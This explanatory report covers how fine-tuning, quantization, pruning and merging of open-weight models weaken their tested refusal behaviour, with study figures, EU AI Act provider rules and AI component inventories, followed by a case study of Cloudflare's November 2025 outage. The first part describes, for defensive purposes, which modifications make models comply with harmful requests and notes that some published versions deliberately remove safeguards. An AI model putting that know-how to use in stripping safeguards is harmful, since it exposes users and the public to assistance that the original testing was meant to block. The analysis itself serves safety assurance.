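A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers decides when to update it, but it may not be running the version the original developer tested. Meta, Google and Alibaba publish models that anyone may modify and republish, and many people do.

### From the tested file to the shipped one

Suppose a developer releases a model called Base-8B and reports that it refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests. A small firm fine-tunes it on emails from utility companies and publishes the result as Base-8B-Utilities. A volunteer compresses that model to fit on a cheaper computer and adds "4bit" to the name. A gas company downloads the compressed model to draft replies to customers. The developer tested Base-8B for safety, but nobody tested either of the later models.

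Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. Its most common form, LoRA, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. Compression makes a model smaller, either by storing each parameter less precisely (quantization) or by removing parts of the network (pruning). People also merge models by combining the parameters of two or more. The merged model inherits test results from each original model, but none of those tests were run on the merged model itself.

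The developer's account of how it trained Base-8B remains true after these changes. Its results about the model's answers, such as refusal rates, accuracy and bias, are all in doubt, just as the emergency brake team's results were after it retrained its classifier. That team could repeat its own tests, but here the developer has the evidence and someone else changes the model.

People who publish modified models rarely provide safety evidence of their own. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) collected 2,688 modified versions of four small models from Hugging Face, the largest public library of models. They filtered the descriptions by keyword, then had a language model read those that remained. Only 147, or about 5 per cent, documented any safety-related intent or measures, and some of those described deliberately removing safeguards.

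### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that developers can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions with answers, and both models then gave more harmful answers on average.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned the newer Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on the same two collections, with no safety-related questions in the data. They then gave the models the 440 requests of SORRY-Bench, which measures how often a model helps with something it should refuse. The rate rose substantially in every case, but it also varied with the random seed. After four passes through the Dolly data, Llama fulfilled 73 per cent of the requests with one seed and 82 per cent with another.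 A firm that tests one fine-tuned model therefore can't assume that the result will hold for the next one, even if it uses the same data and settings.

Safety tests in English can miss a problem caused by fine-tuning in another language. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, translated 1,000 harmless training examples into eight other languages and evaluated 357 models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. When they trained Gemma-3-4B in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. In English, the same model generally complied with fewer harmful requests after training in another language. A company that fine-tuned it on Portuguese emails and repeated the developer's English test would probably find nothing wrong.

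Han and Takahashi used 15 public benchmarks to test models that other people had published. The table shows how six of these models, none of which was made to remove safeguards, differ from the original model. A minus sign means the fine-tuned model did worse.

| Model and purpose | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing help with cyberattacks | Accepting harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| APIGen-FC: calling software functions (Llama) | −1 | −5 | −1 |
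| code-instruct: writing code (Llama) | −3 | −2 | +13 |
| Vikhr-Instruct: following instructions (Llama) | +6 | +12 | −1 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO: conversation (Llama) | −14 | −30 | −1 |
| Sushi-Coder: competitive programming (Qwen) | −13 | −16 | −9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC: using tools (Qwen) | +18 | +8 | −30 |

A model's purpose is a poor guide to its safety. Aegis-SFT-DPO has the largest safety losses on both kinds of harmful request, although its maker documented training it on a content-safety dataset. Qwen3-1.7B-FC looks much safer, but mainly because it refuses more requests of every kind. Small differences in the table mean little because the three language models that judged the answers often disagreed. Where Han and Takahashi measured their agreement, all three gave the same verdict only about 22 per cent of the time.

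### Studies in which safety survived

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that many experiments use arbitrary training settings. They fine-tuned four models on five datasets and asked 1,840 safety questions. They mostly chose tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics, so that they could see which version of each model a practitioner would keep. By the end of training, the two models with 8 billion parameters were about as safe as before, Qwen3-4B was safer, and only Llama-3.2-1B was more harmful on average.

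They also found a flaw in the measurements. Models trained on multiple-choice questions often answered a harmful request with a single letter, and the automated judge marked many of these answers as unsafe even though they help nobody do harm. Some reported losses of safety may therefore be losses of coherence. This explanation is less likely for the results of Fraser and colleagues, whose training data consisted of ordinary written answers.

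The length of training accounts for some of the disagreement. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety usually fell during the first two passes through the data and then recovered. Hawkins and colleagues concentrated on models trained for one pass, where they saw the strongest effects. But Fraser and colleagues saw no recovery over five passes. *RefusalGuard* reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B after training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues found the same model about as safe after training on those problems as before. Details of the training or the tests evidently matter a great deal.

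Safety after fine-tuning also depends on the base model and the fine-tuning method. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) evaluated 235 models fine-tuned on harmless conversations and 96 fine-tuned for coding. Llama stayed comparatively stable, Qwen became slightly safer, Gemma lost the most safety and Mistral varied the most. Adapter methods such as LoRA did less damage to safety than methods that leave the network unchanged and train numbers placed before the user's text. That is fairly reassuring, because about 96 per cent of the nearly 50,000 adapter files the team found on Hugging Face use LoRA.

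Harmful changes can occur even when the average is stable, as with the negative flips in the last section. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) shows this for a common way of protecting a model, limiting the average deterioration over a set of safety examples. If the limit is 0.02 and a deterioration of 1 is unacceptable, up to 2 per cent of the examples can still become unacceptable. Taraghi and colleagues also found losses in particular categories of harm that did not show up in the overall scores.

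### Compression

An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. At 4 bits, a parameter can take only 16 different values within its group, so rounding slightly changes nearly every parameter. People who compress models often check that the answers are still good and assume that the safety behaviour remains too.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether quality scores can stand in for safety tests after quantization, using 51 combinations of model and storage format. In nine of them, the quality score rose or fell by less than 2 percentage points, while the rate of refusing harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Llama 3.2 1B in the 4-bit format GPTQ had the largest drop in refusals. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers, and none of the nine cases changed category.

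Seven of the nine cases used GPTQ or AWQ, another 4-bit format. Q4_K_M also stores roughly 4 bits per parameter, but refusals changed by less than 3 points in that format, as they did in the milder ones, so the number of bits alone doesn't explain the loss. The worst case's quality score rose by more than 8 points, which is a surprising effect of rounding, so something else may have differed too, such as the software that ran the model. A company that downloads the file gets the combined effect either way.

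Pruning can do more damage. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports that small language models refused 66 to 97 per cent of unsafe prompts before pruning, depending on the model family, and 29 to 51 per cent afterwards. Developers usually retrain a pruned model briefly to restore its abilities, and the data they use affects how often it refuses. The original Qwen model refused 97 per cent of unsafe prompts and 51 per cent of harmless ones. Retraining the pruned model with safety examples restored both kinds of refusal. A method that used no safety examples left it refusing 50 per cent of unsafe prompts and 6 per cent of harmless ones. Users might well prefer that model because it refuses them far less often.

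### What is known about the cause

Researchers have several partial explanations for why later training weakens safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists the main ones, including that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and depends on relatively few parameters, so later training easily disturbs it. Another explanation is that the model reverts towards what it learned in its much longer original training.

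Fraser and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning is harmful in itself. They kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca, replaced the answers with ones Llama had written, and trained Llama on the result. This model was much less harmful than one trained on the original answers, which suggests that most of the damage comes from new content or a new style. *DataShield* (2026) examined the internals of models after fine-tuning on harmless data and found that they could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but were more inclined to comply.

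None of this yet lets an engineer predict which modified model is unsafe. Kadadekar tried four internal measurements, and none reliably separated the dangerous compressed models from the others. Han and Takahashi found only a weak relation between how much a model changed internally and how much performance it lost. For now, a "no-impact" decision requires testing the finished model.

Some methods reduce the damage. *RefusalGuard* (2026) restricts what fine-tuning can change, and it preserved refusals much better than ordinary LoRA in the mathematics experiment. Han and Takahashi compute a small add-on once from the original model and attach it to modified versions. It raised the Llama versions' average safety score by 8.5 points, compared with an average loss of 4.9, although both averages include models altered on purpose. In principle, a developer could publish a guaranteed region of parameters,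 like those of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, and require modifiers to stay inside it.

### Who is responsible under EU law

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, such as documenting the model. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on who counts as a provider. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

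According to the law firm Freshfields, a modifier who can't find or estimate the original figure uses a third of 10²³ operations instead, or a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) adds that the new provider's duties cover only the modification, and advises companies to keep a running total in case small changes add up. The one-third rule was still in use in mid-2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

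The threshold is extremely high compared with the changes in these experiments. Training takes roughly

6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

operations, where a token is a word or word fragment. Suppose the developer trained Base-8B on 15 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters much, so a modifier reaches the threshold after about 5 trillion tokens. Hawkins and colleagues used 1,000 examples. At 300 tokens each, that is 300,000 tokens, and a company would have to repeat the exercise about 17 million times to reach a third. Quantization often involves no training at all.

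The threshold at which fine-tuning a model makes a company its provider is easier to defend as a way to allocate paperwork than as a test of safety. Without it, thousands of hobbyists and small firms would have to document models they hardly changed. But staying below the threshold gives a company no evidence about whether the original safety tests still apply. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that such thresholds miss small modifications that raise risk, are somewhat arbitrary, and give companies an incentive to stop just below them.

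A separate rule covers high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses that the Act lists. Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies such a system after it reaches the market becomes its provider. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in the conformity assessment and it affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's intended purpose. This definition fits the evidence better, because a small change with a large effect can qualify. But a company may need to test the modified system thoroughly to learn whether the rule applies. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) also finds it unclear how much change counts as substantial.

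*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that a company might use prompt-tuning instead of fine-tuning so that it can argue it has not substantially modified the system. But in experiments by Taraghi and colleagues, who use the term somewhat more narrowly, prompt-tuning was one of the methods that more often reduced safety.

According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), the initial provider must, where relevant, tell the new provider about known limitations and failures. Providers of high-risk systems will also have to declare the accuracy users can expect, but under a 2026 amendment that duty applies from December 2027 at the earliest.

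Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) discuss measuring changes in behaviour directly in *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, a study for the European Commission's research service. A regulator could compare the original and modified models' abilities, or their answers to each question. Comparing answers would reveal negative flips, which are questions the original model got right and the modified model gets wrong. The regulator would still need a cut-off for when a modified model counts as new, and would have to allow for differences caused by random seeds and unreliable judges.

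### What a component inventory would reveal

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program, which companies use to find out whether they are running something with a known flaw. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what such an inventory should contain for AI systems. An inventory for the gas company's model might include these entries:

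| Element | Possible entry | What the gas company learns |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | Base-8B-Utilities-4bit, version 1.0 | Which model the supplier means |
| Hash value | Checksum of the compressed file | Whether it is running exactly that file |
| Description, including lineage | Fine-tuned from Base-8B, then compressed | That two changes followed the original release |
| External references | Link to the Base-8B safety report | Where to find the report |
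| Security metrics | Score for resistance to manipulation | One test result, perhaps without the version tested |

An attentive engineer could work out from the lineage that the safety report describes an earlier model, but a program could not do so reliably, because the G7 list has no element for safety test results or the tested version. The lineage is part of a general description, and a supplier could easily leave out the compression step.

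Jaradat and Graydon's manifests provide the missing link between the safety report and the inventory. If the developer's safety report included the checksum of the tested file, a program could compare it with the checksum in the inventory and flag the mismatch. The program would also flag some harmless changes, such as saving the same parameters in another file format, but an engineer could resolve those cases quickly.

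Adapters could cause the opposite error, because LoRA can leave the original file untouched and store its changes in a second one. The Base-8B checksum would then still match the safety report after fine-tuning. The inventory has to list the adapter as a separate component, and the program has to treat the base model and adapter together as an untested model. If whoever writes the inventory can't access the file, as with a model on a supplier's servers, the G7 guidance is to mark the hash as unknown.

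Once the gas company knows about the mismatch, it can test the compressed model itself. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, a full audit of fine-tuning procedures like those in the paper takes minutes to hours of computing time. The company should run the same questions on Base-8B, in every language its customers use. The questions should include harmless requests, so that the company can tell a safer model from one that only refuses more often.

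## The Cloudflare outage of November 2025: model data that escaped code release checks

The gas company changes its model rarely enough to repeat its tests each time, but Cloudflare, whose servers stand between websites and their visitors, sends its bot-detection model new data every few minutes. On 18 November 2025 a faulty data file crashed the program that handles the traffic, and visitors to many websites got error pages for about three hours. Privacy Guides' *Cloudflare Explains Plan for Resilience After Multiple Outages* (2025) puts Cloudflare's share at about 20 per cent of all websites. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025), chief executive Matthew Prince called the outage the company's worst since 2019.

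### The bot score and the feature file

Many website owners want to block programs that copy prices or try stolen passwords, without blocking people. Cloudflare's model gives every request a bot score, and a low score means the request probably came from a program. A shop could set a rule that blocks every request with a score below 30.

The model works from features, which are individual traits of a request. A "feature file" lists the ones it should use. Every five minutes, a program queries a database to build a new file and sends it to Cloudflare's entire network. Cloudflare updates the file this often so that the model can react quickly as the people who run bots keep changing their tactics.

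### From a database permission to an error page

Every request passes through Cloudflare's core proxy, the program that applies each customer's settings. Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version, FL, to a new one, FL2, written in the programming language Rust. Prince describes the following chain of events, with times in UTC:

1. At 11:05 engineers changed permissions in the database. Users had always queried tables in a section called "default", which draw their data from underlying tables in a section called "r0". The change let users see descriptions of the r0 tables too. It was part of work to stop one user's bad query from affecting others.
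2. The program that builds the feature file asked the database for the columns of a certain table, without naming a section. Until then the answer had covered only "default". Now it also listed the columns in r0.
3. The program wrote the duplicates into the file as extra features and sent the file to every server.
4. The bot module sets aside memory in advance for at most 200 features. It found more than 200 and reported an error.
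5. FL2 had no instructions for handling that error. The code called "unwrap", a Rust function that returns a result if there is one and otherwise makes the program crash. Visitors then got an error page for any request that depended on the bot module.

The published figures don't fully explain how the file exceeded the limit of 200 features. Prince says that the model used about 60 features and that the duplicates "more than" doubled the number of rows, but 60 rows would have had to more than triple to pass 200. He doesn't explain the discrepancy. The file may have listed more features than the model used. If it had over 100 rows, doubling them would have exceeded the limit, and the real safety margin was less than a factor of two.

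The reported times also differ. Prince dates the start to 11:20 in the text and 11:28 in the timeline, and the monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025) saw failures from about 11:30. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the repair plan published a month later, puts the outage at two hours and ten minutes. This looks like a one-hour slip, since 11:20 to 14:30 is three hours and ten minutes.

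### A fault that came and went

Engineers were introducing the new permissions gradually, one part of the database cluster at a time. The query produced a bad file only if it ran on a part that already had them, so the network could fail, recover five minutes later when a good file arrived, and then fail again. Once every part had the new permissions, every file was bad and the failure became continuous.

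The gradual change to the database did little to contain the damage, because each bad file still went to the whole network. If a quarter of the cluster had the new permissions, about one file in four was bad, and the network was down about a quarter of the time. Releasing the file itself in stages would have limited the failure to a small part of the network.

The pattern also misled the engineers, who didn't expect an internal error to repair itself. They suspected a very large attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, happened to go down at the same time. An automated test had detected the problem at 11:31, but the team was not confident that the feature file was the trigger until 13:37. They restored an old file less than an hour later.

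The old proxy, FL, didn't crash. It kept passing traffic but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked low scores would have turned away many real visitors, while customers who didn't use the scores noticed nothing. This failure was harder to detect than a crash, because a monitor that counts error pages would have found nothing wrong with FL even while a shop's rule blocked all its customers. Cloudflare nevertheless considered the old proxy's behaviour less harmful, and at 13:05 it switched two internal services back to an earlier version of the proxy.

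### The assumptions that failed

The permissions change worked as intended, and the new database query result was more accurate than the old one. The fault was the assumption that the result would list the columns of only one section. This assumption is context in Kelly and McDermid's sense. An engineer reviewing the new permissions could have traced their effect to the proxy only if somebody had recorded that the feature file depended on the permissions.

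Cloudflare also trusted its own files more than its customers' input. Programmers routinely check what customers send, because it may be malformed or hostile. After the outage, Prince promised to treat files that Cloudflare generates "in the same way we would for user-generated input". That is sensible, because a file can be wrong even when it comes from a trusted source.

The limit of 200 features was a reasonable safeguard against excessive memory use, but it was a mistake to treat it as unreachable. Calling unwrap is defensible where a programmer can prove that no error will occur, but here the only evidence was that the file had always been about the same size. The margin left room for engineers to add features over the years, but not for a query that returned duplicates of existing ones.

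Finally, Cloudflare's procedure for releasing code did not apply to data. *Code Orange* explains that a new version of the software goes first to employees' traffic and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on the free plan. If monitoring detects a problem, the system automatically restores the old version. A configuration change, by contrast, reached the whole network within seconds. Successful releases of FL2 were good evidence that it worked with the usual files, but little evidence that it would work with an oversized one. FL2 would have failed DO-178C's condition that code must cope with badly structured parameter data.

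### Whether this was a machine-learning failure

The outage was arguably not a failure of the learned model. The model made no wrong prediction, and even FL's zeros meant only that no valid score existed. The causes were an incomplete query and an unhandled error, which are ordinary programming mistakes. A hand-written list of blocked addresses, sent out in the same way and read by the same kind of code, could have crashed the proxy just as easily.

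The argument for releasing model data quickly is that a bot detector gets worse if it doesn't change, whereas the formula in the hypothetical emergency brake can stay the same for years. Cloudflare therefore built a fast route for sending this data to every server, and its checks on code did not cover that route. Hand-written detection rules also need frequent updates, so learning is not the only reason to build such a route. But a person who writes a rule will usually look at it before release. Nobody looks at 288 automatically generated files a day, although anyone who had opened the bad one would probably have noticed that the features appeared twice.

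Cloudflare's description of the cause has shifted. Prince blamed a change to database permissions. *Code Orange* called the trigger an automatic update to the bot classifier, and by May 2026 Cloudflare (2026) was describing a failed rollout of a machine-learning classifier. The last description goes a little far, since nothing in Prince's account suggests that anyone had retrained the model. More accurately, the data supply of a learned module failed. A safety case could have contained sound evidence about the model's accuracy and the proxy's code and still have missed this failure.

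The security company CrowdStrike had a similar outage in July 2024, when a data update for its detection software crashed millions of Windows computers (The Hacker News, 2024). CrowdStrike checked such updates automatically, but a bug let a faulty one through. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* quotes the company as saying it also relied on tests from March and on earlier successful releases. Its remedies, listed in Cyber Security News' *CrowdStrike Publishes Technical Root Cause Analysis of Faulty Falcon Update*, resemble Cloudflare's and include adding checks while the program runs and releasing data in stages.

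### What Cloudflare changed

Cloudflare finished its repair programme in April 2026. A new system called Snapstone packages a configuration change or data file, releases it gradually, monitors the effect and reverses the change if something goes wrong. If a server can't read a new feature file, it now keeps using the last good one ("fail stale", in Cloudflare's terms). If it has no good file, it lets traffic through ("fail open"). Cloudflare has also banned unwrap outside tests and build scripts, and an AI reviewer flags code that breaks the rule.

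Cloudflare claims that it would now detect the November fault before it affected more than a small percentage of traffic. That is believable, because keeping the last good file would prevent the crash even if the staged release failed to catch the fault. But some servers would then work with older data. If a staged release took 15 minutes, the last servers would receive each file three cycles late. Sites that depend on bot scores would also have to admit bots for a while whenever the system failed open.

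These repairs work best against files that crash a program. A file could also have the right structure but the wrong contents, such as 60 properly formatted features, several of which describe the wrong trait. The table compares four possible checks against both kinds of fault.

| Check on a new feature file | Duplicate features, as in November | Right structure, wrong contents |
|---|---|---|
| Count the features and look for repeats | Finds it | Misses it |
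| Load the file into a spare copy of the proxy | Finds it | Misses it |
| Send it to 1% of servers and count error pages | Finds it | Misses it |
| Score the same stored requests with the old and new files | Finds it | Finds it if enough scores change |

The last check resembles a count of negative flips. Suppose Cloudflare scores 100,000 recent requests with both files, and 2,000 that passed the shop's rule with the old file score below 30 with the new one. The change can't come from a wave of new bots, because the requests are the same. The new file could still be correctly catching bots that the old one missed, so Cloudflare would need to know how many scores a good update normally changes.

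### Later incidents

Cloudflare had a second large outage on 5 December 2025, before most of the repairs were in place. Engineers were gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability, and an internal testing tool couldn't handle it. They switched the tool off through the global configuration system, which didn't release changes in stages. According to Cloudflare (2025), this exposed a bug that had gone unnoticed for years, and sites that account for 28 per cent of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic were affected for about 25 minutes. No learned model was involved, which supports the view that the release path mattered more than the model.

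This time the old proxy failed and FL2 did not, so neither version was safer in general. The engineers had used a "killswitch", a control for quickly disabling a rule, on a type of rule nobody had tried it on before. In November, Prince had promised more killswitches, among other changes. They are useful, but like other software safeguards, they need their own tests.

The third incident came from the repair programme. On 20 February 2026 a new program was supposed to delete blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to announce. The program's query left a value empty, so the database service returned every customer's blocks instead of only those awaiting deletion (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). As in November, a query returned too much and the next program used the result without checking it. Tuber and Trumic give the duration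 as 6 hours and 7 minutes, but their timeline, from 17:56 to 23:03, comes to 5 hours and 7 minutes.

The program withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. At that rate, removing them all would have taken more than three hours, so working through the list gradually left about three-quarters of them in place. But nothing stopped the program automatically, and the system for quickly restoring an earlier state was not yet in use.

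All of this happened before Cloudflare declared the work complete, so it is weak evidence about the finished system. As of mid-August 2026, Cloudflare's list of post-mortems showed no later outage, but it also left out the February outage. No public incident seems to have tested the new release path with a malformed feature file.

Wrong scores have continued to cause smaller problems. On 3 December 2025, customers' rules blocked traffic because of an incorrect score of 1, according to IsDown's *Outage in Cloudflare* (2025). Pingoru's *Bot Management* (2026) records wrong scores for some legitimate requests on 3 June 2026. It is unclear from the notices whether model data caused these errors. In the most worrying case, described in Cloudflare's *Bot Management Issues* (2026), Cloudflare disabled two faulty bot detections in May 2026 and found that the problem had affected some customers since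 before 1 April. It then turned the detections back on in stages.
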